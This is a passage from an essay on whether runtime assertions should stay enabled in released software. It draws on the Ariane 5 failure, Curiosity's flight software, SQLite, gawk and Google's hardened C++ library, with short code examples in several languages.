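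Programmers who favour offensive code often call their approach "fail fast", also the title of an article by Jim Shore. Inspirel's *Cheating With Asserts*, which refers readers to Shore's article, summarises the reasoning. A program should detect an unexpected condition as early as possible and stop, on the assumption that not running is better than running wrongly, which Inspirel considers true in most cases. A violent crash is also more likely to get the attention of someone who can fix the program.

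I think the second reason is the better argument because it applies even when a single wrong result would do little harm. A default value can hide a bug for years while the program produces thousands of wrong results. In the steadiness example, a crash on the first day would have led to a fix, but the defensive routine would return a believable 0 every day, and no one would have a reason to look for the reversed subtraction.

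McConnell accepts this argument during development. He recommends offensive programming, a term he credits to Michael Howard and David LeBlanc. He says assertions should abort the program, so that programmers can't get into the habit of pressing Enter to dismiss a known problem. If a program is written to handle five kinds of event and receives a sixth, it should fail in a way nobody can overlook.

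After release, though, he wants users to have a chance to save their work, so developers should remove any check that causes a hard crash or have it write to a log instead. They should still keep the checks for important errors. In a spreadsheet, he would keep them in the code that calculates and could leave them out of the code that redraws the screen, since most users would rather have a messy screen than a wrong tax return.

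Others would keep the crash in released software too. In *Assert in production*, dtornow grants that crashing in production feels like giving up, but argues that "continuing after a violation is worse than crashing". The bugs that remain after release are the ones that testing missed. McConnell's policy makes them harder to notice when nobody is watching for them, and a log helps only if somebody reads it. But a user who loses an afternoon's writing to a crash over a harmless bug gains nothing from the developer finding that bug quickly.

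McConnell's example of keeping checks after release is Mars Pathfinder, whose engineers deliberately left some of their debugging code in the flight software. When an error occurred after the landing, they used that code to find the cause from Earth and sent up a corrected program.

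## Two spacecraft: Ariane 5 and the Curiosity rover

Pathfinder's engineers could send up a corrected program because the spacecraft was still working when they found the fault. The engineers of the first Ariane 5 rocket had no such chance, because it broke up about 40 seconds after taking off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996. Its software had detected an error in a calculation that was no longer needed, and had responded by shutting down two working computers.

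### Forty seconds of flight

The European Space Agency and CNES, the French space agency, appointed an Inquiry Board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to a single number.

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units to measure which way it was pointing, each with gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. The active unit sent its measurements to the rocket's main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The second unit ran the same software on the same hardware, so the main computer could switch to it at once if the first failed.

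The units came almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4. Part of their software, the alignment function, worked out before launch which way was down and which way was north. It assumed the rocket was standing still, so its results meant nothing after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight.

On Ariane 4, this let controllers resume a countdown halted in the last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

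The alignment function calculated the *horizontal bias*, a measure of the alignment's precision that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software stored this as a 64-bit floating-point number, then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value exceeded that limit and the conversion raised an exception.

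| Seconds after main engine ignition began | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode, with the alignment function set to run for another 50 seconds |
| about 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The conversion fails in the standby unit, which shuts down |
| about 36.75 | The same conversion fails in the active unit, which shuts down |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| 47 | The alignment function would have ended |

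The specification required any unit that raised an exception to signal the failure to the rest of the rocket, save the details in permanent memory, and stop its processor. The standby unit stopped first, so the main computer had nothing to switch to when the active unit stopped too.

The active unit was now sending a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer wrongly calculated that the rocket had turned off course, and swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct the error. The rocket veered more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The force of the air tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system as designed.

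The inertial units had failed immediately and visibly, as offensive programming recommends. But the main computer processed their failure signal as a measurement, which caused a silent failure in that computer.

### Four conversions out of seven

The engineers had foreseen that a conversion might overflow. They analysed every operation in the units' software that could raise an exception, and found seven variables at risk. They added protection for four of them. In Ada, the language of the software, the difference might look like this:

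```ada
--  Unprotected: a value that does not fit raises an exception
BH_16 := Integer_16 (BH);

--  Protected: the nearest value that fits takes its place
if BH > 32_767.0 then
   BH_16 := 32_767;
elsif BH < -32_768.0 then
   BH_16 := -32_768;
else
   BH_16 := Integer_16 (BH);
end if;
```

The protected version is the kind of defensive programming that Meyer disliked, but it would have saved the rocket. The unprotected version also detects the bad value but has no code to handle it.

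Protecting a variable takes computing time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80 percent for the units' computers. Presumably the remaining 20 percent was a reserve in case a calculation took longer than expected. If so, the engineers were giving up one safety measure to keep another. They left three variables unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or well below the maximum.

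This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it. The companies involved had even agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

The Board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". A unit can't restart in flight, because working out the rocket's orientation again is too difficult. The shutdown rule made sense for random hardware faults, which were the failures its designers had in mind. If each unit independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down during a flight, both will break down in only one flight in a million, so it is sensible to shut down a faulty unit and use the other.

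A second unit adds almost no protection against a software error, because two units running the same program on nearly the same measurements will fail together. The Board traced the rule to a habit of treating software as correct until someone shows it to be at fault, and recommended the opposite assumption.

It also recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data. The second recommendation suits a software error better than a broken gyroscope, because a broken gyroscope's data could steer the rocket off course while a working unit stands by. A unit that detects an error could instead stop if the other unit is working, and keep sending data if it is the last one.

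A realistic test on the ground would have exposed the problem. The project team had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered them fully tested already. The simulations used software models of the units instead. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

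### Would a contract have saved the rocket?

In *Design by Contract* (1997), Jean-Marc Jézéquel, a French software researcher, and Bertrand Meyer used the accident to argue for the method named in the title. They put the loss at about half a billion dollars but did not blame the engineers for leaving out a check. The engineers' analysis had been right for Ariane 4, and engineers may omit a test for something they have proved impossible. The mistake, they argued, was to reuse the software without a precise statement of what it required. The 16-bit limit appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code.

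Jézéquel and Meyer proposed a precondition:

```eiffel
convert (horizontal_bias: INTEGER): INTEGER
    require
        horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

"Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane" argues that contracts would probably have prevented the Ariane 5 crash. A precondition limiting the routine's input might have failed during testing. It could also have stayed on in flight, although the paper concedes that limits on computing time would probably have ruled this out. Most importantly, reviewers would have seen the precondition in the routine's published description and checked every call against it.

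Leaving the precondition enabled in flight would not have helped. Without a `rescue` clause, its failure would have raised an exception and shut down both units, just as the failed conversion did.

Ken Garlington, who wrote flight-control software for American fighter aircraft, disputed the other two claims as well. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997), he first objected to the precondition itself. It applies to an integer, but the overflow happened while the software was converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the program would have failed before checking the precondition. The precondition also accepts every negative number, although numbers below −32,768 don't fit in 16 bits either.

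The right value for `Maximum_bias` is not obvious. Programmers often scale a measurement to make full use of the available integers. Garlington's sample program spreads values from −25 to 25 over the whole 16-bit range, so 20 becomes 26,214 and the largest acceptable value is 25. A programmer who writes 32,767 in the precondition, because that is the largest 16-bit integer, will let a value of 30 through and get an overflow.

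Even with a correct precondition, a reviewer would have needed to know how large the horizontal bias could become on Ariane 5. That depended on the trajectory, which was not in the specification. The company that made the units might not have had anyone who knew enough about the whole rocket. A reviewer from the main contractor could have looked up the trajectory, but the main contractor had agreed to leave it out of the specification, and its staff may have tended to think it was unimportant.

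Similarly, testing with assertions on would have missed the error because no test gave the units Ariane 5's trajectory. If one had, the conversion would have overflowed and exposed the error without any assertion.

The article started a long argument among Ada and Eiffel programmers. Jézéquel collected some of it on a web page, beginning with a message from Robert Dewar, a computer scientist who helped to write the Ada compiler GNAT. Dewar agreed that an interface should state its requirements, but found the claim for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing", since almost any extra care at that point would have prevented the crash. Jézéquel replied that he and Meyer had never called contracts sufficient or necessary. He said the necessary step was to check a component's specification before reusing it. Wes Groleau, an engineer at a defence company, thought writing down the limits might have prevented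 the failure, but that "probably" was too strong.

The same page quotes Garlington's objections to testing with assertions on and then flying with them off. The two versions run at different speeds, so the tests can miss faults that depend on timing. The two versions also contain different machine code, and Garlington had documented cases in which Ada compilers generated correct code with checks on and incorrect code with checks off. Hoare had warned of such differences in 1973. Nick Leaton, an Eiffel supporter, answered that nobody should write safety-critical software with a compiler they don't trust. That is reasonable advice, but a team may not discover the compiler problem until it turns the checks off.

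The Board's findings fit Groleau's view best. The Board wrote that every critical device should come with a declaration of its limits, and that such a declaration would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. This supports Jézéquel and Meyer's main point, although the declaration could have been written in English just as well as in Eiffel. But someone would still have had to compare the limit with the trajectory, and the project did not require anyone to do so. There is stronger evidence that a realistic test would have caught the error, because the investigators ran one and it failed in the same way as the flight.

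### Can a check be worse than the error?

Groleau (2002), in *C.A.R. Hoare on liability*, posted Hoare's story about the Elliott customers to a newsgroup for Ada programmers. Dewar replied, with Ariane 5 as his example, that run-time checks "can be deadly" if nobody has analysed what happens when they fail, because they can turn a trivial error into a disaster.

Dewar's rule was that a program should never contain a check whose failure does more harm than leaving the check out. He argued that Ariane 4 had broken this rule. If its engineers had shown that the check could never fail, they should have removed it, and if they had not, they were lucky that no Ariane 4 blew up.

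Robert Eachus (2002) agreed with the principle but rejected the example. Ariane 4's engineers had analysed the conversion before deciding how to handle it. The disaster came from reusing their software on Ariane 5, which flew differently, without repeating the analysis.

Mark Biggar, another member of the newsgroup, suggested that the check was there to detect broken hardware, a possibility Dewar had overlooked. On any trajectory that Ariane 4 could fly, an overflow would mean that a sensor had broken and was sending nonsense. Shutting down the unit would then be the right response, because the other unit could take over.

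The Board's report supports parts of both positions. Ariane 4's horizontal bias could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight, and the designers did intend exceptions to deal with hardware faults. But the Board found that the designers had left this variable unprotected without analysing or fully understanding which values it might take after lift-off. So Ariane 4 was safe, but its engineers had less evidence for this than Eachus and Biggar supposed.

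In the inequality from the section on Hoare, *S*, the loss from stopping, was the whole rocket. *L*, the loss from letting the error through, was probably close to zero, because the alignment function no longer had a purpose. However, other equipment may have used the number. Garlington points out that programmers often convert a value to 16 bits to send it to another device. If nothing else depended on the number, the rocket would have kept flying had the software ignored the overflow.

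Overflows can still do harm. Another member of the newsgroup recalled an old FORTRAN program in which an occasional overflow sent some very large machinery to a very awkward position. Dewar did not recommend switching off every check. A team has to show that the program handles each failure properly if the checks stay on, or that nothing serious will go undetected if they are turned off. Without either analysis, in his view, nobody can tell which program is safer.

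### Holzmann's rules

Gerard Holzmann led the Laboratory for Reliable Software at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds and operates many of NASA's planetary spacecraft. In *The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006), he proposed ten rules for safety-critical C programs. He kept the list short so that programmers would remember it, and wrote the rules so that a tool could do most of the checking.

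The fifth rule sets a minimum average of two assertions per function, and another rule limits a function to about 60 lines. Assertions must not have side effects, and one that a tool can prove never fails doesn't count, so a programmer can't meet the minimum with conditions such as `1 < 2`.

The rule also requires the program to take an explicit recovery action when an assertion fails, such as returning an error to the caller. The following function counts the items in a linked list, in which each item contains the address of the next:

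```c
int count_items(const struct item *p)
{
    int n = 0;
    while (p != NULL) {
        if (!check(n < MAX_ITEMS))      /* logs a failure and returns false */
            return LIST_ERROR;
        n++;
        p = p->next;
    }
    return n;
}
```

If a bug made the last item point back to the first, the loop would run forever without the check. C's `assert` would end the whole program, but here only the function ends, and the rest of the program can continue if the caller notices the error. Holzmann's seventh rule therefore requires callers to check return values. It also requires each function to check its arguments, even if the caller has already checked them. Meyer wanted to forbid this kind of repeated test.

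In 2006 Holzmann still allowed developers to disable assertions after testing where speed was critical. In *Assertive Testing* (2015), published after Curiosity had landed, he told them not to. He compared removing assertions before release to a car maker removing seat belts and airbags after crash tests. The airbag is a better comparison than Hoare's life jacket because an airbag that goes off by mistake can hurt someone.

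Holzmann also rejected the argument that assertions slow programs down too much. He wrote that a system that can't spare the time for a few extra comparisons is working too close to its limit, and that its developers should restructure the code. The engineers of Ariane's inertial units had faced this problem and left out the comparisons.

### Curiosity in flight

Curiosity landed on Mars in August 2012. JPL's coding standard first required an assertion in every function of more than ten lines. JPL later replaced this rule with a minimum assertion density of 2 percent, for the flight software as a whole and for each module. The finished software reached 2.26 percent, or about one assertion for every 44 lines. At that density, a program of a few million lines contains tens of thousands of assertions.

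JPL had disabled assertions after testing on earlier missions, but on Curiosity it left all of them on in flight. By default, a failed assertion put the spacecraft into the safe mode that Bright recommended, a predefined state that let engineers find the cause before resuming normal operation.

Entering a safe state is a good response to a failed assertion during most of a mission. The spacecraft mainly coasted on the nine-month journey to Mars, and a rover can stay where it is on the surface. A false alarm at either stage wastes some working time. If the assertion has found a real fault, stopping may prevent damage that nobody could repair from Earth.

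Landing is different because Curiosity would have crashed if it had stopped to await instructions. *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, a NASA guide, cites JPL's definition of critical events as sequences that must succeed for a mission to reach its goals, and lists parachute deployment as an example. Curiosity's parachute opened about three minutes before touchdown. In the last minute, the rover and its rocket-powered descent stage dropped away from the parachute and flew down to the surface. A radio signal took 14 minutes to reach Earth, so engineers would have learned of a problem long after the crash.

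JPL changed its arrangements for the landing, though published descriptions of the software do not give a separate rule for failed assertions in that phase. The rover had two main computers, which ran together only during the landing, so that the backup could take control if the first failed. The backup had a simplified version of the landing program, which the engineers named "second chance". They wrote it because two computers running the same program offer little protection against a bug in it, as the Ariane 5 failure had shown.

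Two different programs can still share a mistake, especially if both follow the same wrong specification. Garlington had similarly pointed out that even if someone other than the programmer writes the assertions, both people may misunderstand the problem in the same way. The second landing program still gave the rover a fallback for failures that affected only the first. The first computer didn't fail, so the backup never had to take over.

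The successful landing is weak evidence for keeping assertions enabled. If no assertion fails, enabling them affects only how long the software takes to run. JPL also used four automatic code analysers, held 145 code reviews, and searched critical parts of the software for timing errors with a tool that tries every possible order of events. Programs with more assertions tend to have fewer remaining defects, but this may be because careful teams write more assertions.

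### What happens after the check fires

Ariane's designers and Curiosity's designers both chose to stop when the software found something impossible. The consequences depended on what was ready to take over, and on how long the vehicle could wait:

| Where the check fails | What follows | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 on the launch pad | Controllers can stop the countdown | A delay |
| Ariane 5 in flight, one faulty unit | The main computer switches to the other unit | None, if the other unit works |
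| Ariane 5 in flight, an error in the shared software | Both units stop | The rocket |
| Curiosity on the way to Mars or on the surface | The spacecraft waits in a safe state | Working time |
| Curiosity during landing, with nothing to take over | Nobody controls the descent | The rover |

Engineers therefore need to apply Dewar's rule separately to each phase of a mission. The overflow check in Ariane's inertial units could have been useful on the launch pad, where a shutdown would have led engineers to investigate, but forty seconds later it was worse than no check. The engineers could have kept the check and changed its response at lift-off, for example by recording the overflow and continuing to send the rocket's orientation.

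Such a change would have needed its own tests. Holzmann observes that error-handling code is often the least tested part of a program, and code that runs only after a rare failure is easy to neglect. The shutdown procedure in Ariane's units worked as specified, but nobody had tested how the rest of the rocket would respond when both units shut down at once.

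## What live checks cost: SQLite, gawk and Google's C++ code

Holzmann thought that any well-designed system had time for a few extra comparisons. Many assertions need no more than that, but some read a whole data structure every time they run, so the slowdown from leaving checks on varies widely. It is threefold in SQLite, a database engine, and averages 0.3 percent in Google's C++ services, which run a much narrower set of checks.

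### SQLite: five thousand assertions, none in the release

SQLite is a database engine that runs inside other programs instead of on a separate server. Web browsers and phone apps use it to store data such as history and messages. Version 3.22.0, from January 2018, contained 5,290 assertions. According to SQLite's page on `assert()`, many of these are in code where speed matters, and the program runs about three times slower with assertions on, though they are all off in the release build.

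In 1973 Hoare was willing to give up as much as forty percent of a program's speed for security, but not half. Leaving assertions enabled in SQLite would reduce its speed by about two thirds.

The developers' second reason comes from their testing goal of 100 percent *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), a demanding standard best known from flight software. Tests must make every decision in the program go both ways and show that each part of a decision can change the outcome on its own. For `if (a && b)`, that takes three tests: one with both parts true, one with only `a` false, and one with only `b` false.

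A live assertion makes full test coverage impossible. The compiler turns `assert(n > 0)` into a branch that ends the program if `n` is not positive. If the assertion is correct, no test can make `n` zero or negative at that point, so coverage stays below 100 percent. SQLite's developers want full coverage of the program they deliver, so they have to take the assertions out.

They can be strict about this because a programmer may write `assert(X)` in their code only with a proof that X is always true. Other programmers can then rely on X when they read the code. A comment stating the same precondition might be out of date, but the tests check the assertion in hundreds of millions of cases.

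Even a true condition may need some care. A damaged database file is bad input rather than a bug, so it must not trigger an assertion. Where a condition holds only for sound files, the developers combine it with a flag called `CORRUPT_DB`:

```c
assert(CORRUPT_DB || n_entries > 0);
```

The flag is normally true, so this assertion passes whatever the file contains. Tests on a file known to be sound set the flag to false, and then the assertion fails unless `n_entries` is positive.

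### ALWAYS and NEVER

The developers use two other macros, `ALWAYS(X)` and `NEVER(X)`, when they believe a condition is always true or always false but have no proof, or only a complicated proof that a later change might invalidate. Version 3.22.0 had 88 uses of `ALWAYS` and 63 of `NEVER`. A third macro, `testcase(X)`, marks a condition that should be true in some tests and false in others. For example, `testcase(n == 10)` next to `if (n >= 10)` makes sure that some test tries exactly 10, where off-by-one errors occur.

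The macros behave differently in the three builds that SQLite uses for testing:

| Macro | Debug build, for functional tests | Coverage build | Release build |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assert(X)` | Stops if X is false | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| `ALWAYS(X)` | Stops if X is false | Counts as true without a test | Tests X |
| `NEVER(X)` | Stops if X is true | Counts as false without a test | Tests X |
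| `testcase(X)` | Does nothing | Does some harmless work if X is true | Does nothing |

SQLite uses `ALWAYS`, for instance, when it closes a *cursor*, which marks a position in the database. It has to remove the cursor from a linked list of all open cursors. In simplified form:

```c
struct cursor **p = head;
while (ALWAYS(*p != NULL)) {
    if (*p == closing) {
        *p = closing->next;         /* unlink it */
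        break;
    }
    p = &(*p)->next;
}
```

The cursor is always on the list, so the loop should always end at `break`. If a bug elsewhere has damaged the list, the debug build stops and a developer investigates. In the release build, the loop reaches the end of the list and finishes without reporting an error. Without the test, it would read past the end of the list into unrelated memory.

SQLite has about 150 live checks, but they recover instead of stopping the program. Its developers say that an `assert` should not serve as a safety net, while Bright and Holzmann want a safety net in the released program. Much of this disagreement is about the word `assert`, because SQLite's live checks are also a safety net.

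A weakness of the coverage figure is that it excludes the recovery code. The coverage build treats each `ALWAYS` as true, so the compiler leaves out the code that handles the false case. The release build contains that code, but no test has run it. The developers accept this and keep the code simple enough to verify by reading, typically a single `return`. This is a mild version of the problem Holzmann described, that programmers rarely test their error handling.

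### How far SQLite's example reaches

SQLite answers two of Hoare's objections better than most programs that remove their assertions. Its developers run their tests on all three builds and require the same answers from each, to catch differences between the debug and release versions. The tests would probably catch an assertion with a side effect, like Sun's `names.remove(null)`. The developers' rule is also to omit only assertions they have proved true, as Hoare wanted. Their proofs rely on human reasoning, which can be wrong, but the tests give them a second source of evidence.

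In the inequality *c* < *p*(*L* − *S*), this testing makes *p* small, and the threefold slowdown makes *c* large. *S* may also be large, because SQLite runs inside another program and a failed assertion would end the whole browser or phone app.

A single figure for 5,290 assertions doesn't show how much each one slows the program. Probably a minority of them cause most of the slowdown, and the developers could remove those and keep the rest, as some Microsoft teams did. But the coverage rule prevents them from keeping the rest, because even the fastest assertion adds a decision that can only go one way. Few teams aim for full MC/DC. The others have no such reason to remove their fast assertions, but they also have less evidence that their assertions are true.

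### gawk: a bug that only Windows users could see

Arnold Robbins maintains gawk, the GNU version of the text-processing language AWK. In October 2025 he tracked down a bug that was discovered only because gawk's Windows build kept assertions enabled. The ordinary Unix build defined NDEBUG, which disables assertions, so Unix users would not have seen one fail.

In *To NDEBUG or not to NDEBUG, that is the question*, Robbins (2025) asked a Unix history mailing list, many of whose members have decades of experience, about disabling assertions with NDEBUG. He understood why programmers removed assertions on the PDP-11, the small computer on which Unix and C developed. But computers had since become many orders of magnitude faster, and he wondered whether defining NDEBUG by default was now just an old habit that stopped people from finding and reporting bugs.

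Clem Cole replied with a comparison Hoare had made 52 years earlier. Cole likened assertions to a life preserver and advised against going without one, because you never know when you might be washed overboard. He added that carefully placed assertions should have a negligible effect on performance.

Dan Cross thought the answer depended on what a programmer asserts and how often. He proposed measuring the program with and without assertions, and defining NDEBUG, which removes them, only if that makes the program substantially faster and the speed matters. Steve Jenkin took a similar position. He asked how many programs are still limited by the processor, given the huge, slow frameworks people now use to build applications. But he also considered it unprofessional to waste computing resources in heavily used production software, where the waste uses energy and costs money.

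Marc Donner worried about security, and he blamed leftover debugging features in a Microsoft database product for the spread of the Slammer worm. Debugging code that opens an unprotected network port doesn't belong in a released program. His concern is a reason to remove debugging features that accept commands from outside. An ordinary assertion doesn't accept commands, but an attacker who finds an input that triggers one may be able to crash the program at will.

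The firmest opposition came from Steffen Nurpmeso in November, after the discussion had moved to a companion list. He totally disagreed with leaving assertions in shipped code. He saw them as basic preconditions for developers, which should never fail in mature code. He thought programmers should write ordinary error handling for any condition that had even a slight chance of being false. He had also seen packagers sometimes enable a program's debugging code, and he did not want normal users to have to deal with "such development mess".

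His point about error handling is close to SQLite's rule, and it works for programmers who can tell which of their conditions might fail. Robbins's bug shows how hard that can be. Robbins, or whoever wrote that part of gawk, presumably believed the assertion, but it was false on somebody's computer.

Nurpmeso also warned that debug and optimised builds behave differently, especially in programs that do many things at once, where a small change in timing can expose or hide a fault. In the argument over Ariane 5, Garlington had used nearly the same point to argue against switching assertions off after testing. The point is correct and is a reason to have only one build, but it doesn't settle whether that build should contain the assertions.

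A failed assertion is also more useful if it records enough information about the failure. Cross complained that C's `assert` prints the condition but not the values in it, so a developer learns that two numbers differed but not what they were. David Barto wrote on the COFF list that when a former employer's program was about to exit unexpectedly, it saved hundreds of megabytes of data about its own state, including what each of its thousands of threads was doing. Developers loaded this "x-ray" into a database at their office and searched it for the cause. Few programs need anything so elaborate, but developers can learn a good deal from a crash at a customer's site if they prepare for it.

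### What happened when gawk switched them on

Two days after asking, Robbins had fixed the bug and decided to enable assertions in the next release, after reviewing them and doing a little performance testing. That release was gawk 5.4.0, which the Linux news site LWN (2026) covered in February. According to the release announcement, the assertions in gawk's C code are now enabled by default, and anyone who wants to disable them must edit the build files by hand.

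gawk can keep a program's data in a file between runs, but one set of assertions had made this slow for files of a gigabyte or more. According to the list of changes in Dubbs's *gawk-5.4.1*, a ticket for the Linux From Scratch project, the next version fixed this by disabling the assertions in `support/pma.c`, the source file that manages this data, while leaving gawk's other assertions on.

This is roughly what Cross had recommended, except that some of the measuring happened after the release. Robbins could have avoided the problem by leaving every assertion off, as before, but Unix users would then have kept running a program with hidden bugs. The evidence is only one bug and one slowdown, neither of which seems to have done much harm, but it suggests that a maintainer can change a decades-old default without much trouble and correct the exceptions when they appear.

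### Google's hardened C++ library

Google faced Robbins's problem on a far larger scale. It had to decide whether to turn on certain checks in an enormous amount of old C++ code that had always run without them.

C++ programmers usually keep a list of values in a `std::vector`. C++ counts from 0, so if `v` is a vector with 12 elements, `v[12]` is out of range. The language doesn't require a check, so the program's behaviour is undefined. A `std::optional` holds either one value or nothing, and reading a missing value is undefined too. Dionne, Rebert and colleagues (2025), in *Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale*, argue that the standard library is one of the best places to start making C++ safer, because programmers everywhere build on these types. One change to the library adds checks to all the code that uses it.

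Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes the company's adoption of *hardened* libc++, a form of the LLVM project's C++ standard library with added safety checks. The library checks that each access to a vector element is within bounds and that an optional is not empty before a program reads it. Google turned these checks on in its Chrome browser in 2022 and later made them the default for its server software, including the most performance-critical parts of Search, Gmail, YouTube and Maps. A very small number of components remained exempt.

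These checks closely resemble the subscript tests in Elliott ALGOL and likewise miss a wrong subscript that is in range. They also cover only the library's own types, so C++ code can still reach memory through a bare address, or *pointer*, with no check.

Google's main reason was security. Out-of-bounds accesses accounted for 40 percent of the memory-safety attacks that its researchers had tracked in the wild over the previous decade. Hoare had given the same reason in 2009, using `gets` as his example.

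### From tests to production

Hoare's FORTRAN users had abandoned his translator because subscript checks stopped their old programs at once. Google avoided this by adding the checks gradually. In the talk *Safety at Scale*, Google engineer Yasuda (2025) says the team first tried the checks in late 2022, only in development builds. The team then enabled them in tests, in a pre-production environment, in a few production services, and finally, in 2024, across the whole infrastructure. It fixed the bugs that appeared at each stage before moving to the next.

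Google reported in 2024 that the checks had uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some of them over a decade old. Yasuda later gave a higher estimate, on the order of a thousand each in tests, pre-production and full production. These figures are rough. The bugs found in full production matter most for this debate, because they had got past the same checks in testing and pre-production, and a team that removed the checks before release would have missed them. Elliott's customers had said much the same about subscript errors, without giving numbers.

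The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google's security staff played the attackers, and would have prevented an earlier one. Google expects them to prevent between 1,000 and 2,000 new bugs a year.

Across production, the rate of *segmentation faults*, crashes that occur when the operating system stops a program for accessing memory it isn't allowed to use, fell by 30 percent. Google credits the drop to the bugs it found and fixed. But a failed bounds check also crashes the program, and that crash isn't counted as a segmentation fault. Some bugs that used to cause segmentation faults might now cause failed checks instead. Those are easier to trace, because the check fails where the mistake happens, but the total number of crashes may have fallen by less than 30 percent. Before the rollout, Yasuda recalls, the team worried that crashes would increase, because errors that had only occasionally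 caused trouble would now stop the program every time.

### What the 0.3 percent covers

Google's engineers had assumed that bounds checks would be too expensive for production. When they measured, the average cost across services was 0.30 percent.

The compiler removes many of the checks. In this loop, for example, the check inside `v[i]` would repeat the test that the loop has just made:

```cpp
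for (size_t i = 0; i < v.size(); i++)
    total += v[i];
```

If the compiler can see that `i` is always less than the size, it deletes the second test. Profile-guided optimisation, which compiles a program using a record of which parts run most often, also helps. Google found one unnecessary check in the library itself, and removing it lowered the overhead, which had been 0.35 percent.

In a handful of performance-critical places, programmers use an explicitly unsafe access that skips the check, and reviewers examine each of these carefully. The 0.3 percent figure is therefore the overhead of checking nearly everything, after Google had exempted some of the code that checks slowed most. A company that turns the checks on everywhere and then makes a few exceptions can expect a similar overhead, but the figure is a poor guide to the overhead of a bounds check in the tightest loop of a video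 encoder.

A critic on Mastodon suggested that the figure might be small only because Google's code was so slow in other ways that nobody would notice a little more work. Chandler Carruth, a C++ specialist who had worked on the project, replied that a fairly small number of very busy services dominate the average. Google has large teams that work only on making those services more efficient. The critic's general point is sound, since a lot of extra computation can add little to the running time of a program that is mostly waiting for a disk, but it doesn't seem to explain this result.

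With 0.3 percent overhead, a company with a million servers would need about 3,000 more to do the same work. Google acknowledges that the rollout took substantial computing resources, but considered it worthwhile. Sutter mentions in *Poll* that Apple has also deployed the hardened library across its platforms.

### Why the costs differ so much

The total time an assertion takes is the time for one evaluation multiplied by the number of evaluations, and each of these can vary by a factor of a million.

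A bounds check takes about as little compute as any check can. The Elliott compiler needed two comparisons because an ALGOL array could start at any subscript. A C++ vector always starts at 0, and the compiler treats the subscript as a number that can't be negative, so −1 becomes a huge positive number. One comparison with the size therefore catches subscripts that are too low as well as those that are too high. A modern processor also predicts the result of a test and keeps executing instructions before the test finishes, and its prediction is almost always right for a bounds check because the check almost always passes.

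An invariant of a whole data structure is a different matter. Suppose a program looks up a number in a sorted list by binary search, which looks at the middle element, discards the half that can't contain the number, and repeats. Doubling the list adds only one step. The search works only if the list is in order, so "the list is sorted" is an obvious precondition to assert. But confirming it means comparing every element with the next:

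| | 1,000 elements | 1,000,000 elements |
|---|---|---|
| The search itself | about 10 steps | about 20 steps |
| Bounds check at every step | about 10 comparisons | about 20 comparisons |
| Assertion that the list is sorted | 999 comparisons | 999,999 comparisons |

With a million elements, the assertion does about 50,000 times as much work as the search. A faster computer doesn't help much, because the ratio stays the same and people with faster computers keep longer lists. Something similar may have happened in gawk. Its slowdown appeared only with very large files, which suggests that at least one assertion did more work as the file grew.

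LLVM's *[RFC] Hardening in libc++* proposes four modes for the hardened library, each with all the checks of the one before. The first has none, the second adds fast checks that matter for security, and the third adds other fast checks. Only the fourth includes slow ones, such as those that make an algorithm's running time grow faster with the amount of data. The second and third modes are meant for production and the fourth for debugging. A team that ran the fourth on its servers would see a much larger slowdown than Google did.

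Even a single comparison can be expensive if it runs often enough next to very little other work. The blog post *runtime asserts are not free* (2023) prompted a discussion of a loop that copies one array into another, much like this one:

```c
for (int k = 0; k < count; k++) {
    assert(copy[k] < LIMIT);
    copy[k] = original[k];
}
```

Without the assertion, a compiler can use instructions that copy several numbers at once. With it, the program might have to stop between any two copies, so the compiler will often copy the numbers one at a time. One reader noticed that the assertion tests the old value in `copy`, just before the next line overwrites it. A programmer who meant to check the numbers being copied would get slower code without that check.

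Some assertions slow a program noticeably, and others add almost no running time. Speed is a weak general argument for NDEBUG, because the flag removes the fast checks along with the slow ones. It is a good argument for disabling particular checks, and gawk's developers disabled the assertions in one file for this reason.

### Rust's two kinds of assertion

The programming language Rust lets programmers choose, for each check, whether it can be turned off. A release note for the build tool Meson, *Rust now supports the b_ndebug option*, compares Rust's `debug_assert!` to C's `assert`, since programmers can turn either on or off when compiling. Rust's plain `assert!`, according to the note, "cannot be turned off, and is not designed to be". By default, `debug_assert!` runs in debug builds and is left out of optimised ones.

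Suppose the bank from the first section also keeps a list of every amount that a customer has moved into savings, and nothing ever leaves the savings account. A Rust version of `save` might be:

```rust
fn save(a: &mut Accounts, amount: i64) {
    assert!(amount > 0 && amount <= a.current);     // every build

    a.current -= amount;
    a.savings += amount;
    a.deposits.push(amount);

    debug_assert!(a.savings == a.deposits.iter().sum::<i64>());   // debug build only
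}
```

The precondition takes two comparisons, so it stays in the release, where it would stop the careless standing order. The last line adds up the customer's whole history on every transfer, which is fine in a test with five deposits but wasteful for a customer with fifty thousand.

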